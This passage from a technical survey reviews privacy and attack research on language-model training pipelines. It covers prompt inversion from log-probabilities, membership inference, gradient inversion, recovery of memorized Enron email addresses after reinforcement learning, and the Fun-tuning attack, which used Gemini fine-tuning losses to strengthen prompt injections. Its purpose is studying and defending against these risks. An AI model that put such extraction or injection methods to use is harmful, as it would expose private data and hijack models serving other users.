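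In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) compressed the set of log-probabilities for each response token so that an inverter could use up to 64 tokens. The previous method used the whole vocabulary's log-probabilities, but only for the first token. A chat model often paraphrases parts of its prompt as it answers, so later tokens can reveal prompt words that the first does not.

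The table shows the share of hidden prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly. The new method's inverters were trained on two million instructions.

| Type of prompt | Best earlier inverter | New method, one token | New method, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those in training | 23% | 24% | 51% |
| Coding requests | 17% | 3% | 60% |
| Conversations about helpfulness and harm | 7% | 2% | 13% |

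Compression reduced the resources the attack needed, and the additional tokens made it more successful. The earlier inverter used only the model's written output and also had a different design, so the rise from 17% to 60% doesn't isolate what log-probabilities add to ordinary text. A matched test would train the new inverter on the same 64 tokens without their log-probabilities.

The coding result is also the most favourable to the attacker. With the same settings, the attack recovered 22% of coding requests from Llama 3 Instruct, compared with 57% from Llama 2 Chat. System prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot, were harder still to recover, with a token F1 of only 34 to 38 before the inverter had any extra training on such prompts. An inverter trained on Llama 2 did worse against Mistral 7B than one that used only text, so an attacker probably needs to train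 an inverter on the particular model they are targeting.

A reward trainer usually needs only one log-probability per position, for the token the model wrote, while this attack uses several thousand. Self-distillation over the whole vocabulary is the exception. A file of the teacher's probabilities would preserve the teacher's last hidden state at every position, and that state depends on the reference solution. Nobody has tried to recover a reference solution from such a file, but the attacks on hidden states suggest that it could work.

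That file is less likely to exist because it would take so much storage. Nazir and colleagues needed more than 500 gigabytes to store their compressed data for two million prompts with 16 tokens each. The uncompressed probabilities would take about eight times as much space.

### Membership from token log-probabilities

One log-probability per position can still reveal whether a model trained on a text. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) studies fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on a smaller collection of texts. Its attack, EZ-MIA, compares the fine-tuned model with the original at the positions where the fine-tuned model's most probable token is wrong.

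Those positions are informative because training on a text leaves its largest traces where the model was predicting badly, often without making the correct token its first choice. A training step raises the correct token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.95 when p is 0.05.

The attack adds up the increases in log-probability at these positions and divides the sum by the total of the decreases. If the changes are +0.9, +0.5, −0.2 and +0.2, the score is 1.6/0.2, or 8, which suggests the text was in the training data. Changes of +0.3, −0.4, +0.1 and −0.4 give a score of 0.5.

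Ilić and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training texts and 10,000 others from the same dataset, each 128 tokens long. For XSum, a collection of news articles, the table shows the share of members found after three passes through the training data. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

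| Model | Full fine-tuning, 1% false positives | Full fine-tuning, 0.1% | LoRA, 1% | LoRA, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 33.1% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 96.1% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 98.1% | 17.6% | 4.3% |

The fine-tuning method mattered more than the size of the model, although LoRA's protection weakened as models grew and also varied with the data. On AG News, another collection of news texts, the attack found 46.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate when Llama 2 was fine-tuned with LoRA. In a smaller test with full fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL, the attack found 54% of members at the same false positive rate after one pass over the training data and 90% after three.

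Storing a log-probability for each token, rather than one average per text, seems to expose most of the signal that EZ-MIA exploits. An older attack uses the same two models but compares only their overall loss on each text. On GPT-2 and XSum, it found 14.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with EZ-MIA's 82.6%.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, found no such advantage. They improved an attack called RMIA, which measures how probable a text is under the target model relative to reference models, then counts how many other texts from the same source score lower. With 1,000 other texts, there are only 1,001 possible counts, too few to separate the strongest candidates. InfoRMIA uses the average margin between the suspected member and the other texts instead. On GPT-2 models fine-tuned on AG News, this raised the share of members found at a 0.1% false positive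 rate from 1.6% to 12.0%, while the AUC hardly changed.

The token-level version scores each token against the rest of the vocabulary and averages the results. At a 1% false positive rate, it found 20.2% of members after one pass through AG News, while the version that scores whole texts found 23.0%. After four passes, the token-level version found more, 20.6% compared with 16.2%. Averaging over all tokens may lose much of what EZ-MIA gains by selecting the positions where the model is wrong.

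The token scores are more useful for finding out what a model has memorised. On AG News, people's names and the titles of artworks had the highest average membership scores. But on a dataset of invented personal records, tokens containing private details had slightly lower scores than the others, and some of the texts with the highest scores contained no private details. A successful membership attack on a whole document is therefore weak evidence that the model remembers the sensitive part.

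### Pretraining data and the dispute over membership inference

Membership attacks have been much less successful on pretrained models than on fine-tuned ones. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies that cast doubt on attacks on pretrained models. Duan and colleagues found that attacks on a range of models barely beat random guessing. Das and colleagues found that the attacks did only slightly better than "blind" methods, which don't use the model at all. Maini and colleagues argued that many apparent successes came from differences between older and newer texts.

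Signals of membership in the training data are likely to be weak. A pretrained model is trained on an enormous number of texts, most of them only a few times, so each has little effect. The distinction between members and non-members is also unclear, since a web page outside the training data may share long passages with one inside it.

How researchers choose the members and non-members can greatly change the result. MIATuner, an attack that trains a language model on labelled examples to recognise members, had an AUC of 0.96 against Pythia-410M on a benchmark called WikiMIA. On Wikipedia texts from another benchmark, MIMIR, its AUC against the same model was 0.51. MIMIR takes both groups from the Pile, a large public text collection whose creators shuffled it before dividing it into training and test sets. In WikiMIA, the two groups differ in ways that a classifier can learn without detecting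 membership. Researchers can also misuse a sound benchmark. Tao and Shokri excluded one attack from their MIMIR results because its code used known non-members from the test, which gave it some of the correct labels.

Makhija and colleagues suggest that earlier attacks failed because they used only the model's output. Their method, memTrace, runs a text through the model and measures how concentrated each layer's attention is, how much the hidden states change from one layer to the next, and how confident each layer's predictions are. For Pythia-1B, this produces 2,085 numbers per text. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then learns to separate texts that were in the training data from texts that were not.

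On MIMIR's texts from Wikipedia, PubMed Central and Hacker News, memTrace had AUCs between 0.59 and 0.90 across seven models. The nine output-based attacks had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56. The middle layers were the most informative, which would explain why attacks based on the final output miss the signal.

These results are promising, but they don't settle the dispute. The random forest learns from labelled members and non-members, and hidden states contain much information about the text itself, so it could have learned a difference in subject or style between the two groups. MIMIR's shuffling makes this less likely, and so does MIATuner's failure on the same texts, since it also learned from labelled examples. But MIMIR removes non-members that overlap heavily with the training data, which makes the groups slightly different. When Makhija and colleagues used a version with a stricter filter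 for computer code, memTrace's AUC on Pythia-1B rose from 0.73 to 0.84. The remaining non-members may have been less familiar to the model, or easier to distinguish from members by their text alone.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by computing the same 2,085 numbers with a control model trained on neither group. If the random forest still separated the texts, it would be detecting something other than membership.

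Makhija and colleagues also report only the AUC. Their classifier trains on most of the roughly 2,000 texts in each benchmark set, which leaves too few to measure success at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The evidence so far supports a serious risk for fully fine-tuned models and a small one for individual pretraining texts when an attacker sees only output. The risk when the attacker sees the model's internals is unresolved. Work by Puerto and colleagues suggests that attacks on pretraining data can still succeed when the attacker tests many documents together.

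### Text from gradients

Most research on recovering text from gradients concerns federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together by sharing gradients instead of data. The attacker is usually the server that collects the gradients, and it has the model's weights.

*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack on classifiers based on BERT, an early language model. The attack program starts with random embeddings, computes the gradient they would produce and adjusts them until that gradient resembles the real one. It then rearranges the recovered words to improve the match. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the developer switched off dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training. Feng and colleagues' program also estimates which parts dropout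 disabled.

In one example, the program recovered "mary is shorter than five feet" perfectly. In another, it recovered all the right words but in the wrong order, producing "was running to the car the child?" The table gives average scores out of 100 on sentences of five to nine words, measuring overlap with the original words and with pairs of neighbouring words.

| Sentences in the batch | Overlap in words | Overlap in word pairs |
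|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 64 |
| 2 | 79 | 53 |
| 4 | 75 | 44 |
| 8 | 69 | 35 |
| 16 | 68 | 34 |
| 32 | 55 | 27 |

Larger batches help protect the text because the gradient is an average over all the sentences in the batch. But even the batch of 32 contained fewer than 300 words. The attacker in these tests knew each sentence's length and category, though removing that knowledge made little difference.

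Newer attacks use a property of the attention layers. An attention layer multiplies the hidden states of its input tokens, Z, by a weight matrix W_Q to produce "queries", Q. The gradient of the loss L with respect to that matrix is

∂L/∂W_Q = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

Every column of this gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the tokens' hidden states. Suppose hidden states have three entries and the batch has two tokens, with states (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Every column has a zero in its third entry. An attacker can rule out any token with the state (0, 0, 1), but not one with (0.5, 0.2, 0), because that state is also a weighted sum of the two real ones. When hidden states have thousands of entries and the batch has few tokens, wrong candidates rarely pass this test.

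An earlier attack, DAGER, tests candidate tokens this way, but small errors in the gradient can make it reject the right ones. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead moves embeddings gradually towards the set of possible combinations. On Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT, TIGER did slightly better than DAGER when the gradients were exact. With a little noise added, DAGER recovered almost nothing, while TIGER's word-overlap score stayed above 70. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, which reads text in both directions and so can't be attacked one token at a time, TIGER scored 60 with batches of up to 16 sequences.

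The equation also shows why long batches are safer against this kind of attack. If a batch has at least as many tokens as a hidden state has entries, the tokens' states can usually be combined to make any list of that many numbers, and the test no longer rules anything out. For a model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, eight responses of 512 tokens reach this limit. Responses in Zhao, Xie and colleagues' mathematics experiments were far longer, so a gradient averaged over even one GRPO group would normally cover well over the required number of tokens.

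Trainers often process a batch in small pieces to save memory, and a debugging tool might store the gradient from a single short response. That gradient would expose the prompt as well as the response, because the model's predictions depend on both. If the response's advantage is zero, the reward part of its gradient is also zero and reveals nothing about the text.

### What an attacker would need from a reward pipeline

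The table begins with signals that can reveal an unknown text and ends with signals that only help an attacker test a text they already have. The last column is based on the trainers and services described earlier, and practice varies.

| Signal | What else the attacker needs | Does a reward pipeline normally keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities for thousands of tokens at each position | The ability to query the same model and train an inverter | No, though full-vocabulary self-distillation computes them |
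| Hidden states at every position | The weights, or hidden states for the attacker's own texts | No, unless a developer saves them to train probes |
| Gradient of a small batch | The weights at that point in training | No, though checkpoints often keep running averages of gradients |
| One log-probability per token | A candidate text and the original model, or other reference models | Sometimes, and some training services return them to customers |
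| Summaries of attention and hidden states | A candidate text, access to the model's internals, and labelled members and non-members | No, beyond averages over a batch |

The signals that reveal the most are also the largest, which is one reason pipelines discard them. For a 1,000-token response, a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer would produce about a billion attention weights. Developers who want to study a run may keep a small sample, and the number of prompts exposed would then depend on its size. Developers more often save checkpoints, which contain running averages of gradients from many batches, computed with slightly different model weights. None of these experiments tried to recover text from such averages.

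Token log-probabilities are the signal most likely to leave the trainer. A trainer that penalises drift from a frozen reference model already computes the differences EZ-MIA needs, but it computes them for responses the model has just written. An insider who can see these differences in a log can often read the responses there too. To test whether a particular text was in the training data, the insider would have to run that text through both models.

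A customer of a training service can do this by submitting the text. But a customer who fine-tunes their own copy of a public model already knows the fine-tuning data. The only training data they don't know is what the original model was trained on, and attacks based on output do badly on that data. The danger is greater when the service starts from a model that someone else has fully fine-tuned on private text, especially if the attacker can also get the model as it was before that fine-tuning.

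## What reward training leaves in the released model

A developer who keeps every training log secret still reveals some information by releasing the model, because the rewards have changed its weights. EZ-MIA and similar attacks look for signs of these changes in the probability the model assigns to a text the attacker already has. They work badly for RLVR because the owner of a prompt collection doesn't have the responses the model wrote during training, and so has no fixed text to test.

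### Detecting a training prompt from changed behaviour

Liu and colleagues designed Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (DIBA) for this situation. It needs only the prompt, which it gives to both the released model and the checkpoint from before RLVR to measure how differently they behave.

The measures come from GRPO's update rule. For each token in a response, the trainer multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by a coefficient:

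m = A + β (p_ref / p − 1)

Here A is the advantage, p is the token's probability under the current model, p_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Suppose A is 1.73, β is 0.1, and training has raised the token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The second term is then 0.1 × (0.5 − 1), or −0.05, and m is 1.68. The advantage pushes the model towards successful responses, and the penalty pulls it back slightly. An outsider can't see either term but can look for their effects on how often the model solves the prompt and on its token probabilities.

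DIBA samples eight responses from each model. A program checks the answers, which gives a success rate before and after training. For each token that the released model wrote, DIBA also computes

k = r − log r − 1

where r is the token's probability under the old checkpoint divided by its probability under the released model. If the two models agree, k is zero. It is 0.19 if the released model gives the token twice the old probability and 0.31 if it gives half. The average over all tokens estimates how far the model has drifted on that prompt. A classifier combines the success rates, the drift and two related measures of log-probability into one score.

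Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics problems, using GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant that skips groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. They compared DIBA with 13 versions of older attacks, some of which they adapted to score the model's own responses. The table gives the best result among those 13 for each measure.

| Training | DIBA, AUC | Best older attack, AUC | DIBA, members found at 0.1% false positives | Best older attack, members found |
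|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 0.713 | 0.588 | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| GRPO, 7B | 0.749 | 0.598 | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| DAPO, 3B | 0.835 | 0.606 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| DAPO, 7B | 0.819 | 0.645 | 10.7% | 1.6% |

The success rate after training separated members from non-members best on average, but on its own it identified essentially no members at the strict false-positive rate, where drift was the best single measure.

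The test conditions favoured the auditor. A full training run made 60 passes over the problems, and DIBA did no better than chance early in training, before the model became more accurate on its training problems than on others. The classifier also learned from labelled members and non-members, which the owner of a stolen prompt collection would not normally have. Its results fell sharply when Liu and colleagues trained it on models that had used a different RLVR algorithm, although a different model size mattered much less. The results at low false-positive rates are also imprecise, because the evaluation had only 508 prompts and a rate of 0.1% therefore allowed no false positives.

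DIBA is weakest on problems that the original model already solves every time. The update rule gives every response to such a problem an advantage of zero, so the problem leaves little trace. On problems that both the original and trained models always solved, which made up 23% to 38% of the prompts, DIBA's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55, about chance. On problems that neither model ever solved, the AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. On the rest it ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, and DIBA found 13% to 28% of members at the strict false-positive rate. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a developer did not use a prompt, especially an easy one. The false positives were mostly easy prompts too, because a model can improve on a problem it never trained on by practising similar ones.

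Strengthening the drift penalty did little to hide the training prompts. In the one case where it clearly reduced detection, the model had almost stopped learning from them.

### What a training log would add

Liu and colleagues did not test an auditor who has the training log, so any claim about what the log would add is an inference from how GRPO trainers work.

Anyone who reads a log that contains the prompts can see which ones were used in training. A log without the prompts could still hold the quantities that DIBA has to estimate, including the number of successes in each group and the probabilities from both models. DIBA uses only the first and last versions of the model. It estimates success rates from eight samples, so for a problem that the model solves half the time, the estimate is typically off by about 18 percentage points. A log could show the actual successes at every pass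 through the data, but a reader would still have to match an anonymous row to a prompt, perhaps by comparing success rates on saved checkpoints.

The log would also cover DIBA's blind spot, since it may hold the responses to problems that the model always solves.

### Testing a preference pair

Preference data does contain fixed texts, so an auditor can test them directly. PREMIA, an earlier attack that Liu and colleagues describe, takes a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response and computes

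score = p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred) − p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)

If training has tripled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If both probabilities have risen by 10%, the score is zero. The auditor needs the exact wording of both responses, whereas DIBA requires only the prompt and a way to check answers.

The score suits methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the language model on the pairs themselves. In a pipeline with a separate reward model, the released language model may never have trained on either response, so its probabilities would probably contain less evidence of the pair. An auditor with access to the reward model could instead compare its scores for the two responses.

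### Stored signals and expressed signals

A model's hidden states can contain evidence of membership that does not show up in its output. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the information in hidden states separately from how much of it the model uses. They trained a simple probe to predict each token of a reference solution from the hidden state before it. The probe's improvement over a guess based only on token frequencies shows how much information the hidden state contains. They then passed the same hidden state through the model's own output layer. The output layer's improvement shows how much of that information the model uses. For each measure, they compared the change in members with the change in non-members.

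Supervised fine-tuning changed both measures more for members than for non-members. In the Active Data Reconstruction Attack (ADRA), the attacker instead uses reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model to reproduce candidate texts. This training made the output layer worse at predicting all the texts, but less so for members. In a stronger version of the attack, the difference between the groups at the last layer was 0.18 nats on one set of competition problems and 0.20 on another, or about 20% more probability per token. The information in the hidden states showed no comparable difference. So ADRA mainly changes how the model reads out a membership signal and has little effect on how it stores that signal.

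That result concerns reinforcement learning by an attacker. For ordinary reward training, Dai and colleagues found hardly any change specific to members in either measure. They mixed 64 problems into a set of 640 GRPO training prompts for Qwen2-7B and held back another 64. The original model solved each of these problems in some but not all of 32 attempts, so training had something to reinforce.

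| Model | AUC from the loss on the reference solution | Accuracy on members | Accuracy on non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.491 | 14.1% | 13.2% |
| After RLVR | 0.494 | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning, two passes | 0.908 | – | – |

Reward training raised the loss on the reference solutions by 0.56 nats per token, equally for members and non-members. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training did not reward learning the wording of the solution. The accuracy gap between members and non-members grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, though more of this came from accuracy falling on non-members than from it rising on members, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points.

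This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that likelihood attacks transfer poorly to RLVR while success rates carry information. Dai and colleagues also used much lighter exposure, equivalent to two passes over the data. They describe other detectors, by Yongding Tao and colleagues and by Hongbo Zhang and colleagues, that use a further behavioural trace, the tendency of a model's reasoning to become less varied on the problems it practised in reward training.

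### Personal data from before reward training

Reward training can also expose data that appears nowhere in the reward-shaping pipeline. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested this with the Enron emails, workplace messages that a US regulator made public while investigating the energy company. Language models memorized parts of this collection during pretraining, but they rarely produce the email addresses in it when asked.

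The researchers chose 200 employees and their email addresses. They left out any address that followed one of six common patterns, such as the first name, a dot and the last name, because a model could guess it. They then used GRPO to train three models on a public set of 1,052 short factual questions that contained no email addresses. The reward was 1 for a response that contained the right answer, 0.1 for a wrong response and 0 for an empty one.

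Before and after training, they asked each model for the employees' addresses in five different wordings, allowing ten attempts. In a separate test, they named no one and asked it to list any Enron addresses it knew.

| Model | Of 200 addresses, recovered before | Recovered after | Real addresses listed before | Listed after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 86.3% | 81.2% |
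| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 | 12.9% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 refused just as often after training, so fewer refusals cannot explain its increase. The two Qwen models refused less often, by about five percentage points, which could account for some of their smaller increases. Qwen3-8B's score on a 60-question knowledge test showed no downward trend. A developer who checked only general ability and refusals could easily miss the change.

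As a control, Zhang and Mireshghallah asked the models for the addresses of 100 invented employees, to whom they had assigned unusual addresses, such as a fragment of the name followed by two digits. The recovery rate stayed at zero, which rules out lucky hits on arbitrary strings. The control is a weaker test of whether the models had become better at guessing how a company forms its addresses, because a good guesser would also miss these unusual ones. The test without names gives better evidence of real recall, because DeepSeek-V3.1 listed many more addresses after training and the share that were genuine stayed at 82%.

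The training questions were harmless, but they partly resembled the test. One asks for a named person's birthday, so at least some of the training involved recalling a personal detail from a name. Repeating the experiment with mathematics problems would show whether that similarity affected the result.

The reported figures also come from the checkpoints with the highest recall, so a developer who chooses a checkpoint for other reasons might release a model that leaks less. The largest model had the largest increase, but the three models also differ in design and pretraining data. All the evidence concerns one kind of personal detail from one company's emails.

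Even so, the study shows that an audit of only the reward data can miss a privacy risk. The prompts, responses and token-level rewards could contain no personal information, and training on them could still make someone's memorized address easier to extract.

### When the scorer has seen the answer

Self-distillation gives a secret a more direct path into the student's weights, because the scorer's prompt contains the reference solution and the token-level rewards may pass on some of that text.

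In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that after self-distillation, Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, began to refer to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. In one response, it worked out an answer and then wrote that the reference solution gave a different one. Such references kept becoming more common over 100 training steps. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

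They explain this with an identity. Let X be the problem, R the reference solution and Y the next token. The loss that self-distillation minimises is

L = L* + I(Y; R | X)

where L* measures the distance from the student to the scorer's average prediction over all plausible reference solutions. The second term is the mutual information between the next token and the solution, given the problem and the response so far. A student that cannot see the solution cannot remove it.

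Suppose a problem has two equally likely solutions. The scorer gives the word "factor" a probability of 0.9 when its prompt contains the first solution and 0.1 when it contains the second. The student's best prediction is 0.5, with a loss of about 0.37 nats. Each update pulls the student towards 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which solution is in the training record. These pulls cancel on average, but a training set usually pairs each problem with one solution, so the student can reduce its loss further by learning which solution goes with which problem.

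Yang and colleagues tested whether sending less information would reduce leakage by trying two narrower versions of the method. One used only the scorer's most probable token, and the other used only the student's. Leakage increased in both, but it increased more with the scorer's top token, which depends entirely on the reference solution.

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) got a more reassuring result in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, which studied models that use tools to handle customer requests and plan trips. Their privileged context came from a stronger model's successful attempt at the same task and contained either the full tool calls, only the tool names, or a hint summarising the attempt. They counted a response as leaking if it contained a term such as "hint", "secret" or "privileged information".

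During training, the share of leaking responses rose with all three kinds of context and was highest with tool names alone. A penalty for using the listed words reduced the share only slightly. When Penaloza and colleagues tested the student version of Qwen3-8B on customer requests without the privileged context, the share did not rise significantly over 300 training steps.

In the main method, the copy that can see the privileged context writes the training responses. It can mention a hint in its prompt without having memorized anything, so the rising curve does not show that information entered the weights. The test without the context is more relevant to a released model, but it counts only mentions of a hint. A student that repeated an order number from its training data would pass as long as it did not call the number a hint.

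The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Penaloza and colleagues also rewarded task success, whereas the self-distillation that Yang and colleagues criticise relies on the scorer alone. The models, tasks and privileged contexts also differed.

### A theorem about zero leakage

Yang and colleagues propose a method called RLSD to keep the detailed feedback without the leakage. The correctness of the final answer decides whether training reinforces or penalises a response, as in GRPO. The scorer, which sees only the correct final answer, decides how strongly this applies to each token. The token's weight and final advantage are

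w = (p_scorer / p_student)^sign(A)

Aₜ = A · [(1 − λ) + λ · clip(w, 0.8, 1.2)]

The clip function keeps w between 0.8 and 1.2. The mixing factor λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 steps, after which the method is ordinary GRPO.

Suppose a correct response has an advantage of 1.73, and the student gave one of its tokens a probability of 0.2. If the scorer gives that token 0.6, w is 3, which the method clips to 1.2. With λ at 0.5, the token's advantage is 1.73 × 1.1, or about 1.90. If the scorer instead gives the token 0.05, w is 0.25, which the method clips to 0.8, and the advantage is about 1.56. Plain self-distillation would have penalised the token in the second case, but RLSD still reinforces it, though less strongly.

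Yang and colleagues state in a theorem that the reference answer cannot leak into the direction of the updates, and they give three reasons. The weights are always positive, so the scorer cannot turn a token's reinforcement into a penalty or a penalty into reinforcement. Only tokens that the student wrote receive an update, so the scorer cannot insert its own wording. Clipping limits the size of the scorer's influence.

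The first reason is correct for each token, but the conclusion is too strong. The model's update is a weighted sum of the gradients for all its tokens, and changing the weights can change its direction. Suppose a response has two tokens with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the reference answer favours the first token, their advantages are 1.90 and 1.56, and the combined update points about 39 degrees from the first axis. If the answer favours the second, the advantages swap and the angle is about 51 degrees, even though both advantages are still positive.

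The reward also depends on the reference answer, because the checker compares the response with it. On a yes-or-no question, reinforcing "yes" reveals that the reference answer was "yes". Every form of RLVR does this, and it is how the model learns to answer correctly. A softmax gives every token some probability, so the student could in principle write anything, but in practice it will almost never write a long, unusual phrase that appears only in the scorer's prompt.

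RLSD therefore limits leakage but does not prevent it entirely. Yang and colleagues plot leakage for plain self-distillation and its two narrower versions but not for RLSD, so the case that RLSD leaks less rests mainly on the theorem. RLSD also averaged 56.2% on five image-and-text benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for GRPO and 52.5% for self-distillation.

The theorem does not cover training logs. While λ is above zero, anyone who has a token's final advantage, the response's advantage and λ can solve the second equation for the clipped weight. Clipping affected only about 3% to 6% of tokens, so the clipped weight would usually equal w exactly. Under idealised assumptions, Yang and colleagues show that the scorer-to-student ratio equals the factor by which a token raises the probability of the reference answer. Someone with the log, the model and a short list of possible answers could run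 the scorer with each answer and see which one reproduces the logged weights. Nobody appears to have tried this, but it would take four runs for a multiple-choice question with four options.

### Learned shortcuts and privacy breaches

When training rewards text that sounds as if its author had a reference solution, the model learns to write that way even when it cannot see one. This makes its answers worse, but the solution it describes may be invented. The output breaches privacy only if it lets someone learn a real detail of the privileged context that they could not have worked out from the prompt or general knowledge.

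In OpenAI's example, Copernicus wants its model to say that the company has a dedicated security team. If the model says so, the training has worked. If it starts adding "according to the policy" to its answers, it has learned a shortcut. If it gives customers a detail that appeared only in the internal policy, it has leaked a secret.

A rough calculation suggests why token-level rewards could make such a breach more likely. Suppose the privileged context contains a random six-digit code, and the student's responses include a guess at it. If only the complete code earns a reward, each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of earning it. In self-distillation, the scorer has the code in its context and rates each digit separately. The student writes the correct first digit about once in ten attempts, gets a positive reward for it, and can then learn the second. If one reward were enough to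 fix each digit, about 60 attempts would reveal the whole code. Real training would need more, but still far fewer than a million. In the version that compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the student could learn a digit without having written it.

RLSD would block this route if the checker required the full code, because every response would fail, so every advantage would be zero and the token weights would have no effect. If the checker tested something else, some responses would succeed, and the weights would slightly favour those with correct digits until λ reached zero.

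## What has happened in deployed systems

### Loss values from Google's fine-tuning service

Nearly all the attacks described so far were experiments on models that the researchers controlled. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) attacked a commercial service, Google's Gemini API, which let customers fine-tune a Gemini model on their own examples without seeing its weights. The API did not return token log-probabilities. Model companies had begun to withhold these, or return only a few, because attackers can use them to refine malicious prompts and recover hidden prompts.

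Google's fine-tuning service reported the loss on the customer's training examples. Customers could set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, so low that the model barely changed during training. With one example per batch, each loss then indicated how likely the original model was to give an answer the customer chose to a prompt the customer chose. Google shuffled the losses before returning them, but it always used the same order for a given number of examples, so the researchers could match each loss to its example.

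Google did not document how it calculated the loss. Labunets and colleagues compared it with average log-probabilities from Google's separate enterprise platform and inferred the relationship

loss ≈ K(prompt) − log p(answer | prompt)

where K is an unknown quantity that depends only on the prompt. In one example, the prompt asked the model to repeat the words "quick brown fox". The loss was 16.1 for the correct answer and 41.7 when "Ham" replaced "Quick". K is the same for both answers, so the difference of 25.6 comes entirely from their log-probabilities. If the service used natural logarithms, the model considered the wrong answer more than 100 billion times less probable than the right one.

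Someone refining a malicious prompt keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt, so K also changes and adds noise. The noise hardly matters for long answers, because the answer's share of the loss is much larger than K. On ten open-ended questions, the correlation between losses and log-probabilities was almost perfect once the answers were long enough. With short answers, ranking ten prompts by loss did not always put the best one first, but the top-ranked prompt was usually one of the best.

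The researchers used this signal for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else, such as a web page or an email. They took 40 injections from PurpleLlama, a public benchmark, and used the losses to choose 40 extra tokens to put around each one. They counted an injection as successful only if the model obeyed it without warning the user. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

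| Version of the injection | Success on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Success on Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| With tokens chosen using random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| With tokens chosen using losses | 65.3% | 82.0% |

The marginal leakage is therefore about 21 percentage points for each model, equivalent to eight or nine of the 40 injections. The random version also beat the original, probably because both searches tried many variants of each injection and kept the most successful. Labunets and colleagues scored the results 20 times and found a standard deviation of about four points, but this does not show how much a second search would differ from the first.

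The losses from one model were less useful for attacking another. Injections developed on Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 72.0% of the time on Gemini 1.0 Pro, compared with 71.5% for the random version, and 89.0% of the time on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 85.5%. Injections developed on 1.0 Pro kept more of their advantage on 1.5 Flash, where they succeeded 56.0% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the random version.

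Each injection took 90 fine-tuning requests of 1,000 examples each, so the researchers collected about 90,000 losses to choose 40 tokens. This took around 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10. Labunets and colleagues describe their fine-tuning jobs as indistinguishable from ordinary ones, although a learning rate too low to train anything seems like a clue a provider could look for.

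The attack manipulated the model and did not recover any training data. Many membership inference attacks also use the loss, but Labunets and colleagues did not try one, and such attacks have worked poorly on pretraining data.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025, Google raised the minimum learning rate from about 10⁻⁴⁵ to 0.001 and the minimum batch size from one example to four. The first limit stops customers from keeping the model almost unchanged during training, and the second mixes several examples into each reported loss. Google continued to report the loss. The researchers doubted that restrictions like these would work in general, because honest customers sometimes need low learning rates to keep training stable.

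There was little time to see whether the new limits worked. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, the API stopped offering tunable models in May 2025, and customers then had to use Vertex AI, the enterprise platform, to fine-tune Gemini.

### What training services return now

Vertex AI, which Google has since renamed, still reports loss values to customers. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists the measurements they receive, and the table compares these with the measurements from three other services.

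| Service | What the customer receives |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Loss, token accuracy and number of predicted tokens at each training step |
| OpenAI | Mean reward at each step, plus prompts, responses and grader outputs at validation steps |
| Thinking Machines | The log-probability of each token |
| Fireworks AI | The log-probability of each token, with or without a training step |

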